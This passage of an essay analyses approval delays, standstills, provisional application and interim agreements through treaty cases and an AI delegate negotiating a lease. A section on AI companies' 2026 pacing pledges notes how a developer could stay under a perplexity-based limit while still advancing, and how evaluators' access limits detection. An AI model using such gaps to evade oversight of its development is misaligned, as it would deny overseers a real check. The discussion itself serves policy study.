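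A smaller case off New England gives similar evidence. The Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument closed to fishing in 2016, about two months after the closure was announced. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* attributes the tuna fishing inside the monument during those months to good conditions that autumn rather than a rush to beat the closure. No tuna boats had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015, but fishing increased just as much in the surrounding water. Squid and mackerel boats did not come, since their main season fell outside the two months.

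The Chinese trading halts of January 2016 suggest that rushes do happen. emLab reports similar behaviour in land development, water withdrawals and climate policy. For example, an owner who expects a ban on clearing forest has a reason to clear it this year. But the fishing studies suggest that the size of a rush is easy to overestimate.

They also show why *d* may be longer than it looks. A government that sees more lorries leaving its rival's missile factory has to work out whether the rival is cheating or had planned the increase a year ago. The researchers in New England could compare the monument with the water next to it, but a government may have nothing similar to compare the factory with. If it accuses its rival because of an ordinary busy month, it could end a deal that both sides were keeping.

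A government could prevent a rush by announcing a reserve and closing it to fishing on the same day. But then it could not first consult the people who live off the fishing, and getting their consent is much of the reason for announcing a closure early.

### What a signature already forbids

International law has its own weak standstill. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. If the state ratifies, the duty continues until the treaty takes effect, unless that is unduly delayed.

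Few acts are serious enough to break this rule. In the example, each day of racing takes 3 from the limit's value of 100, and it would be hard to argue that a single day defeats the limit's purpose. Thirty-three days would defeat it, but a rival that waits until then to complain has already lost nearly all the value it wanted to protect.

A state can also end the duty by sending a letter. The United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court in December 2000, and in May 2002 it told the United Nations that it did not intend to become a party. If a state breaks the duty without sending a letter, usually no court can hear the complaint unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

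The rule would cover even less of what AI delegates do. It takes effect only on signature, so it imposes no duty when two delegates have settled a text but nobody with authority has signed it. It also applies only to states, so it doesn't cover an agreement between two companies.

Article 18 may raise *q* a little, because a state that builds throughout the review gives its rival a legitimate reason to walk away from the agreement. It doesn't help anyone detect sooner that the state is building.

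### AI companies that do not want to slow down alone

The companies building the most advanced AI models face a similar problem. Many of their leaders say development is moving too fast, but each company loses ground if it slows down while the others continue.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if its rivals raced ahead. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

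In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

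In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and in the example their job would be to shorten *d*.

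*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (Homeland Security News Wire). Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

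The United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI that month, along with a channel for reporting incidents. Like the hotline of 1963, such a channel could help one government explain an accident to the other, but neither would learn from it what AI systems the other was training.

### Six weeks alone

Anthropic slowed down on its own in November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies have to move slowly enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop later ones. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

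According to Amodei, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of the lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

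Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to pressure from competition and investors. That is plausible, though Anthropic also describes its wait as an experiment that it may lengthen. If Reuters is right, Anthropic is willing to wait only about a fifth as long on its own as it thinks all companies should.

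The delay also came from a company that was still releasing new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news article, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI kept launching frontier models while calling for a slower pace. The companies reply that they intend to moderate the work, not stop it.

### Who would notice a breach?

A shared limit needs a measurement that every company accepts. In November, Pachocki suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and OpenAI expects it to fall as models become more capable. Companies would agree not to go below a certain level until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor what the models do. However, Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI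 development*.

OpenAI published its own measurements to start the process. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where the company stands, but thought the need for common standards outweighed this. No other developer had agreed to the plan when the article appeared.

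Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict. A simple comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", which might correct for this. He also concedes that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore keep racing while staying within the limit.

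Evaluators who work inside a company might notice more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is evidence that outsiders with good access can measure a company's pace, but a change over a year is much easier to notice than somebody using a new model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait.

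Evaluators may also get less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Evaluators in American offices also can't see what a Chinese company is doing. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) calls technical verification a major unsolved problem, because developers can train models with equipment that is hard to track across borders.

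Amodei wants a law, partly because a single company that ignores voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Under his proposal, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that by 2 December leaders of all four companies had called for limits, but no new law had followed.

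The wait for such a law is also an approval window, and the companies know roughly what the law might forbid. A threshold that applied only to new training would reward any company that finished its next model before the law took effect. Lawmakers could remove this reward by applying the same rules to existing models. There seems to be no public evidence that a company has sped up its training for this reason, and Anthropic's delay is an example of the opposite.

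### When a rival becomes an excuse

Anyone who wants to avoid asking for approval can nearly always point to a rival. A minister can say that she would consult parliament if the other side were not going to use the time to get ahead. This is hard to disprove because the evidence about the rival is often secret, and she could make the same claim if she preferred to race anyway.

Rivals can also distrust the call for joint limits. The White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. He argues that the rules would cost small developers more than large ones. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses this objection, but whoever defines "frontier" would decide which companies are exempt.

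thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer can help show whether fear of a rival is someone's real reason for opposing a pause, since a person who objects only because others would cheat should say yes. Amodei also argues that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so fear of China is only part of his case. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make that fear a weak objection.

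A minister who fears that the other side will race ahead during the review could be asked what standstill she has offered and how soon she would notice a breach. In the example, skipping the review saves both sides 3 a day. A standstill under which cheating would be noticed within a week saves the same amount and still lets parliament read the text.

A rival that could hide a breach for a year is a harder case. But if it can hide a breach during the review, it can usually hide one afterward too, and the limit would then fail even if both governments approved it on the first day. The fear of cheating is a reason to avoid the review only if inspections start when the agreement becomes binding. In that case, the parties could let inspectors in on the day the delegates settle the text, while the rest of the agreement waits for approval.

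## Can an agreement take effect before it is approved?

Letting inspectors in while the rest of an agreement waits puts part of it into effect before anyone has approved it. Governments often do this with whole treaties. Under *provisional application*, the parties apply all or part of a treaty while parliaments and ministers decide whether to ratify it. A party that decides against ratifying can stop applying it.

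The nurse could do something similar. At four minutes past ten, her agent and the landlord's could agree that he takes the flat off the market, she pays a deposit straight away, and she confirms or cancels at six. She could then finish her shift without losing the flat to someone else. She could still turn it down, but she might not get all of her deposit back.

### What Article 25 allows

Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, whose Article 18 restrains states after they sign a treaty, sets out the basic rule. Much of the detail comes from the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who report to the UN General Assembly. The Guide is not binding, but it describes how the rule works and what states have done.

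States must agree to apply a treaty provisionally. They can do so in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty, or through a decision adopted at an international conference. A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, provided that the other states expressly accept. The parties choose the starting date and whether to apply all or part of the treaty. Provisional application is common in some regions. For example, 48 of the 59 treaties in a collection from the Economic Community of West African States provided for it.

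Once the parties start applying an agreement provisionally, they normally have a temporary but fully binding legal duty to carry out whatever they agreed to apply. A state that breaks the agreement during this period is responsible for the breach, even if its own law required a vote in parliament first. The only exception is if its representative broke a fundamental rule about who may agree to provisional application, and any state acting in good faith would have noticed. Parties that want more protection can agree to apply the treaty only as far as their own laws allow.

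Provisional application usually ends because the treaty enters into force. A state can also end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. No fixed notice period applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The International Law Commission considered copying the notice rule for treaties in force but left it out to keep the arrangement flexible. A state can also stop for other reasons. For example, if one partner has seriously broken the agreement, the state can stop applying it with that partner and continue with the rest.

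Unless the parties agree otherwise, any right, obligation or legal situation that arose from carrying out the treaty survives after a party stops applying it. If an importer paid a lower tariff in June and the government withdraws in September, customs officers presumably can't bill the importer for the difference.

The International Law Commission adds that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". The main dispute is often whether a particular government is using it that way.

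Article 25 applies to states and international organizations, so it would not cover the nurse's lease. But she and the landlord could settle the same points in a contract: what starts now, how either side can stop, and what each owes the other afterwards.

### What an early start is worth

The earlier model compared signing at once with waiting for approval. A third choice is to start now and review later. Its value depends on the share of the loss that the principal can recover by stopping a bad deal after it has begun. Call this the *recovery share*, *r*.

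A good deal still brings *V*. A bad deal loses *L* if the reviewer misses it, but only *L*(1 − *r*) if the reviewer catches it and stops it. Since the reviewer catches a share *c* of bad deals, the average result is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *c* × *r*)

In the earlier example, a bad deal loses 500. If stopping recovers 60% of the loss, a bad deal that the reviewer catches loses only 200. Starting now is then worth 95 − 13 = 82 on average, compared with 70 for signing without review and 90 for waiting for approval, if the wait never loses the deal.

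Starting now is therefore better than waiting once the chance that the deal survives the wait falls below 82/90, or about 91%. If half of all deals are gone after 24 hours, the chance falls below that level after 3.2 hours. Waiting eight hours would be worth 71.4 to the nurse on average, compared with 82 for starting now, so she would do better to start the deal and review it after work.

The recovery share makes a large difference:

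| Share of the loss that stopping recovers | Value of starting now | Survival needed for waiting to be as good | Longest wait that pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 70 | 78% | 8.7 hours |
| 30% | 76 | 84% | 5.9 hours |
| 60% | 82 | 91% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 88 | 98% | 47 minutes |
| 100% | 90 | 100% | none |

In the top row, the later review is worth nothing because nobody can correct the mistakes the reviewer finds. In the bottom row, starting now is as good as waiting would be if there were no risk of losing the deal.

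An early start can also be worthwhile for deals that are too risky to sign without review. If a bad deal loses 3,000, signing without review loses 55 on average. Starting now with a recovery share of 60% gains 17 on average, which is better than waiting if approval would take longer than about 46 hours. If the recovery share is below 46%, starting now loses money on average, and waiting is better however long approval takes.

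The reviewer still has a reason to hurry. A slow answer lowers the chance that a deal waiting for approval survives, and it lowers the recovery share of a deal that has already started. If the nurse cancels on the first evening, she may lose a small part of her deposit, but after a month she has moved her furniture and given up her old flat.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer will stop a running deal as readily as she would refuse a proposed one, which may be too optimistic.

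### Syria in 2013

Provisional application can save time in a crisis. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. The Convention would not bind Syria for another 30 days, but the government declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally until then. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, and Syrian personnel began destroying equipment under their supervision on 6 October, eight days before the Convention entered into force for Syria. The UN Security Council had also ordered Syria to cooperate, so the declaration was not the only legal basis for this work.

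The Convention does not provide for provisional application, and its negotiators never discussed it. According to the International Law Commission, the head of the organization that oversees the Convention replied that he would forward Syria's "request" to the member states, and nobody objected. This falls short of the express acceptance the Guide calls for, although the Guide uses Syria as its example.

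The other members could easily agree to an early start because they risked very little. Only Syria had to destroy anything, and if it had changed its mind in the second week, nobody else would have been worse off. But starting early didn't ensure that Syria was honest. Inspectors later found gaps in its list of declared weapons, and international investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

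### Provisional for decades

Other provisional arrangements have lasted much longer than planned. Governments began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for most world trade after the Second World War, on 1 January 1948. They expected a new International Trade Organization to take it over soon, but the US Congress never approved the organization's charter. The GATT remained provisional for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Any government could leave on 60 days' notice, but very few did.

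The European Union's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017. In March 2026, 17 of the EU's 27 member states had ratified it, and France, Italy and Poland were among those that had not, according to Djaghe (2026), a trade consultant's blog. The International Law Commission also mentions international commodity agreements that never entered into force, although their members extended the provisional application past the agreements' end dates.

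A long provisional period can still succeed. GATT members cut tariffs deeply over those decades, and the right to leave at short notice may have made some governments more willing to join. But once an agreement is in effect, a government gains little from holding a difficult vote on it. If nobody ever reviews the agreement, *c* is zero and starting now is worth 70, the same as if the delegate had signed without asking for approval. An end date would force governments to decide whether to approve the agreement, and some provisional arrangements have one.

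### What Russia owes under a treaty it never ratified

A state can refuse to ratify a treaty and still face a very large debt from the period when it applied the treaty provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In the 2000s, Russian authorities broke up the oil company Yukos through tax demands and forced sales. In August 2009, Russia gave notice that it did not intend to become a party.

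The notice ended provisional application, but Russia remained responsible for what it had already done. In July 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion. For 20 years after such a notice, the treaty also continues to protect investments made during the provisional period.

The case depended largely on Article 45 of the treaty, which limits provisional application to what each country's constitution and laws allow. The International Law Commission cites the article as an example of how states can protect themselves. Russia argued that its law did not let a foreign investor take a dispute like this to arbitration without parliament's approval. The arbitrators decided it was enough that Russian law allowed provisional application of treaties in general. In 2016, a Dutch court decided that Russian law had to allow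 the arbitration clause in particular, found that it didn't, and annulled the awards.

A higher court reinstated the awards in 2020. Russia kept appealing, claiming among other things that the shareholders had obtained the awards by fraud, until the Dutch Supreme Court dismissed its last challenge in October 2025. Russia has refused to pay, and the shareholders have pursued its assets in several countries.

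Russia tried to limit its risk, and four sets of judges spent years disagreeing about what the limit meant. An AI delegate that adds "as far as the law allows" to a provisional deal could leave its principal with the same uncertainty. A limit stated as a sum of money would be much harder to misread.

There is a good reason for some obligations to survive an agreement's rejection, though. If none did, provisional application would attract only activity that people can easily abandon. A company will not build a pipeline, for example, in a country that can cancel the company's legal protection the next day.

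### The EU–Mercosur agreement

The newest large example is an interim trade agreement that has applied provisionally since May 2026. The EU negotiated for more than 25 years with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, all members of the South American trade bloc Mercosur. In September 2025, the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, proposed splitting the result into two treaties. The broad partnership agreement needs ratification by all 27 member states. The interim trade agreement contains essentially the same trade rules but needs no national ratification in Europe, because the EU alone is responsible for trade policy. It will end when the partnership agreement enters into force.

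On 9 January 2026, the Council, where the member states' governments vote, authorized the signing and provisional application of the EU-Mercosur agreements. The parties signed on 17 January. Four days later, the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreements are compatible with the EU treaties, according to the European Parliament's *The trade pillar of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*. Parliament has to consent before the EU can conclude either agreement, and its consent vote now has to wait for the Court.

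White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion* (2026) reports that Argentina and Uruguay completed their ratification on 26 February, and that the Commission announced the next day that it would apply the interim agreement without waiting for the court's opinion. The agreement has applied since 1 May.

### Was it lawful to start before Parliament voted?

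Parliament's resolution objects to the split itself because the Council's 1999 negotiating mandate was for a single agreement that the member states would also have to ratify, and the split bypasses national parliaments. Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026), an article that defends the Commission, replies that the Court has held that the EU must conclude an agreement alone if its subject falls within the EU's exclusive powers. It also argues that the agreement the parties signed matters more than the Council's intentions in 1999.

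The objection to the timing is stronger politically than legally. Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council authorize provisional application without a vote in Parliament, but since 2009 the EU has normally waited for Parliament's consent first, as it did with Canada. The trade agreement with the United Kingdom was an exception, but it applied provisionally for only four months, from January to April 2021. According to the same source, the Commission had almost no choice this time, because the Council had decided on provisional application before Parliament went to the Court.

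The split also gave the European Parliament more say over the trade part. According to another article in Verfassungsblog (2026), the Council could have provisionally applied the trade part of a single agreement without giving Parliament a formal say over when it started. A separate interim agreement requires Parliament's consent. But because of the early start, businesses were already trading under the agreement before Parliament could give or refuse that consent.

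Opponents asked the EU to wait for both the Court's opinion and the vote, and an open letter published by CAN Europe, a network of climate groups, called provisional application "profoundly anti-democratic". Dimitrakos (2026), in *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, asks whether entry into force is "pending" when it depends on a favourable opinion and vote, neither of which is certain. Since EU law permits an early start, he thinks the better question is whether it is appropriate.

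Poland asked the Court to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Court's Vice-President refused the suspension on 29 September (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application*, 2026). Poland had to show that serious and irreparable damage was likely before the final judgment. It argued that cheaper food grown with chemicals banned in the EU would endanger health and reduce farmers' incomes. The Vice-President replied that such food could enter the EU before the agreement, that EU safety rules still apply to it, and that Poland had not shown that farmers would have to close. The possibility that the decision was unlawful did not by itself count as irreparable damage.

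In the model's terms, the Vice-President was asking whether the recovery share was close to zero. The order does not settle whether the Council acted lawfully. Poland's main case and the opinion Parliament requested are still pending.

### What seven months have shown

The EU-Mercosur interim agreement has brought trade rules into effect sooner. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts Latin America ties as trade surges under Mercosur interim deal* (2026) reports that trade in goods between the two blocs rose 18% in the first five months. EU exports of apples, pears and some other fruits rose about 30% after a 10% tariff fell to zero. According to la diaria's *Uruguay pidió "voluntad política" y "sentido de equilibrio"* (2026), Mercosur's exports to the EU have grown 27% since May.

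These figures come from the Commission or its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, both of whom are defending the agreement. Some of the increase may also come from price changes or from trade that firms postponed until the tariffs fell. Cuarto Poder's *Esperan fallo sobre acuerdo con Mercosur* (2026) reports that Šefčovič expects the early results to make ratification easier.

The EU can also stop part of the trade without ending the agreement. On 3 September, it suspended imports of Brazilian meat, eggs and honey, pending an audit, because of antibiotics its rules do not allow. MercoPress' *El acuerdo UE-Mercosur, seis meses después* (2026) quotes a tax lawyer who says legal uncertainty about the agreement prevents companies from planning. The Court's opinion could take until early 2028, though Šefčovič expects it in 2027.

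A provisional agreement brings less than an approved one if companies hold back because they don't trust it to last. If a good deal in the example brought 90 instead of 100 for this reason, starting now would be worth 72.5 instead of 82, barely more than signing without any review. An early start therefore helps most with things people can do profitably without a long commitment. A grower can send an extra lorry of pears this autumn, but a manufacturer may not build a factory whose success depends on a court opinion.

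Dimitrakos writes that if Parliament refuses consent, the Council will have to repeal its decisions and notify the Mercosur countries to end provisional application. An adverse opinion from the Court would technically block only the agreement's entry into force, but he finds it hard to see how provisional application could continue.

How quickly a party can end provisional application is open to argument. The agreement's final chapter, in the Brazilian government's *General and Final Provisions*, has no separate rule for ending it, so a notice under Article 25 could end it at once. But the chapter also requires nine months' notice from a party that denounces the agreement, and it extends several references to the "Parties" and to "entry into force" to the provisional period.

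The chapter is clearer about some of the obligations that could remain after provisional application ends. If a party stops applying the agreement provisionally, decisions that the joint committees made during that period no longer apply to it. The agreement also gives private companies no rights of their own, and they can't rely on it directly in court unless a Mercosur country's own law allows it. This makes a claim like that of the Yukos shareholders much less likely.

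### Terms an AI delegate could start at once

Nobody appears to have tested provisional application with AI delegates that negotiate for real principals, but the treaty cases suggest how it might work.

An AI delegate should first put into effect the terms that the parties can undo. The landlord can take the flat off the market and relist it the same day, but he can't undo painting a wall. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) includes examples of treaties in which a few chosen articles apply first. A state joining the Convention on Cluster Munitions, for instance, can apply the article containing the ban before the rest of the treaty takes effect. A promise not to do something is often easy to withdraw, although a freeze can favour one side, as Kennedy feared in 1962.

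Agents should usually wait for approval before sharing confidential information. Suppose two companies' delegates agree to combine their customer records for a joint project. If one company rejects the project a week later, the other can delete the file, but its sales staff will remember the biggest customers. The recovery share for that term is close to zero, so a later review counts for almost nothing in the formula. The companies could start by sharing delivery schedules instead.

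The parties should also agree in advance who pays if one of them stops. If the nurse promises to pay the landlord the 200 that a refusal at six costs him, starting now is still worth more to her on average (74) than waiting eight hours (71.4). The fee must stay well below the 300 she saves by stopping a bad deal, or it will discourage her from cancelling.

Some obligations continue even if the agreement is rejected, and those need a limit. Barclays' planned guarantee of Lehman's trades would have taken effect before shareholders voted, and Barclays would have remained liable even if they rejected the deal. A maximum amount and an end date would have made the guarantee easier to accept in London, although Lehman's trading partners might then have trusted it less.

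For an AI delegate, the limit should cover everything the principal could owe after rejecting the deal, including to people outside it. If the other side needs to spend money before approval, the delegate can promise to repay a stated amount, which gives the other side some security without leaving the principal with an open-ended debt.

The principal also has to decide beforehand which deals the delegate may start provisionally. If it can start any deal that way, it can in effect sign any deal that is hard to reverse. A government usually can't escape a provisional agreement by saying that its representative should have asked parliament. A private principal might have a better chance, depending on the contract law that applies, but relying on that would be unwise. The nurse could tell her agent that it may reserve a flat and pay a refundable deposit, but may never agree to owe more than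 200 if she cancels.

She would also need a limit on the total fees at risk. If the agent reserves ten flats at a risk of 200 each while she is on shift, it puts 2,000 at risk, though each reservation would look reasonable by itself. She can live in only one flat, so she would have to cancel at least nine. The example was based on her cancelling four deals in 100, and the landlords who agreed to a fee of 200 may have assumed a similar rate.

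## Can a smaller temporary agreement hold things still?

An *interim agreement* is a smaller, temporary agreement that holds while the parties negotiate or review the main one. For example, if the nurse's agent reserves a flat until seven, the reservation is an agreement with the landlord that is separate from the lease. Under provisional application, the parties instead carry out the main agreement before approving it. The EU and Mercosur apply their trade deal provisionally, although it has "interim" in its name.

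The difference matters most when the principal says no. If the nurse rejects a lease that has already started, she has to undo whatever has happened under it, whereas if she has only reserved the apartment, there is almost nothing to undo. In the earlier example where stopping recovered 60% of a bad deal's loss, starting at once was worth 8 less on average than a review with no risk of losing the deal. So if the nurse loses nothing by moving in later, she should prefer a reservation as long as it costs her less than 8.

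### Who approves the small agreement?

Interim agreements can be quick to reach because they usually freeze a dispute instead of settling it. Two countries that disagree about how many missiles each should have may still agree not to build any more this year. Neither gives up its claim, and each can match the other's actions in small steps, so it loses little if the other side cheats.

But an interim agreement needs approval too. If that takes as long as approving the main agreement, the parties have gained nothing. The delegate can avoid this delay by staying within authority that the principal granted beforehand.

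Governments have used such authority to avoid waiting for slow legislatures. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, explain that a 1961 US law required a treaty or an act of Congress before the president could oblige the country to limit its arms in a militarily significant way. He could still announce a cut and invite the other side to match it. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and dismantle more than 3,000 warheads. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar withdrawals, without either leader signing an agreement or any legislature voting.

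Moving that quickly meant that neither country was obliged to continue, and neither could inspect the other's work. Six years later, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, the Americans were confident that the Soviet warheads had been moved to Russia but did not know how many Russia had dismantled.

### A missile freeze that outlived its term

The best-known interim agreement on arms fell outside the president's authority. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I: a treaty limiting missile defences and an Interim Agreement freezing launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Under the text in FAS's *Interim Agreement*, neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, and each had a ceiling on its submarine launchers. The freeze would last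 five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. Each side would check on the other mainly by satellite, and neither would hide its launchers. They also agreed that the freeze would not prejudice the terms of a later deal.

Congress had to approve the agreement, which took effect on 3 October, 130 days after the signing. The negotiators had already made an even smaller promise to cover that wait. On 6 May, the Soviet delegation offered to observe both agreements from the day of signature. The Americans accepted on 20 May, on the understanding that neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit, as long as neither announced that it would not ratify. That was stricter than the Vienna Convention's rule for states that have signed a treaty.

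Critics say that interim agreements favour whoever gains from the freeze. SALT I shows how hard it can be to tell which side that is. According to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967. The freeze stopped the Soviet buildup but left the Soviet Union ahead, with about 1,500 land-based missiles to America's 1,054 and a ceiling of 950 submarine launchers to America's 710. Congress asked the president to ensure that a future treaty did not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

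The freeze did not restrict missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, which the United States had learned to build about five years before the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* argues that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the limits on launchers. One senator had hoped in 1972 that neither side would treat the agreement as "a carte blanche for a new kind of arms race", according to the Congressional Record.

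Another objection is that a freeze removes the pressure to finish. In 1972 the United States tried to keep the pressure on by warning that it might leave the missile defence treaty if no fuller agreement followed within five years. None did, but it stayed in the treaty. On 23 September 1977, ten days before the freeze expired, the United States announced that it would keep to the limits while talks continued if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet government announced something similar two days later.

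The two countries signed the fuller treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II*, Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan observed it anyway, as long as the Soviet Union did too, until the United States abandoned the commitment in 1986.

Congress had authorized limits for five years, and presidents then kept some form of limit in place for more than eight years without another vote of approval. Of these cases, this one most clearly supports the fear that a temporary agreement can last without anyone approving it. Still, the later promises were not binding, and Congress could have paid for weapons above the limits. In 1977, the Congressional Research Service's *Implications of Extending the SALT I Interim Agreement* did examine whether an extension would be legal and whether Congress had to approve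 it.

### Six months with Iran

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) agreed on a Joint Plan of Action in Geneva. For six months, Iran would not enrich uranium above 5%. It would also dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20%, which is much closer to what a bomb requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, would check these steps. In return, Iran received temporary relief from some sanctions. The text published by OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, describes Iran's steps as "voluntary measures" and allows renewal by mutual consent.

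President Barack Obama could grant the American part of the relief without a new vote, because Congress had written waivers into its sanctions laws. The measures started in January 2014. The parties extended them that July and again in November, and reached a final agreement on 14 July 2015, nearly 20 months after the Geneva interim plan. The final text, reproduced in Kearney (2015), explicitly builds on the implementation of that plan.

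The plan was meant to last six months, but the final agreement took 20, which gives some support to the view that interim deals let negotiators relax. Still, this plan left each side wanting more, because the main sanctions on Iran's oil and banks still applied and the six powers had only a pause in a programme they wanted to restrict for years to come. Any of the governments could also have ended the plan by refusing to renew it. The plan may have helped the talks succeed, though nobody can know whether they would have succeeded without it.

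Opponents, including Israel's government, complained that sanctions eased while Iran kept its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Yet a pure freeze would have favoured Iran more, since the plan made it give up part of its uranium stock. An interim agreement can correct an unfair starting position, but each correction brings it closer to settling the whole dispute, and the negotiators lose the speed they wanted.

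### A tariff truce with no end in sight

By April 2025, the United States had raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised its own to 125%. In Geneva that May, the two governments cancelled most of the increases, suspended another 24 percentage points for 90 days and kept 10 in place. They renewed the truce in August for another 90 days. In October, in Busan, South Korea, they agreed to extend it to 10 November 2026. They extended it again in September 2026, and it now runs to 10 January 2027.

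US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China met in September to see whether they could do "a bigger deal", but he did not promise one by January, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A new Board of Trade had held its first session six days earlier, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports, and the governments have a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The day after the summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the tariff deal as unfinished.

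| | First term | What followed | Did the US Congress vote on the interim deal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years from October 1972 | A fuller treaty in June 1979, never ratified | Yes |
| Joint Plan of Action | Six months from January 2014 | A final agreement in July 2015 | No |
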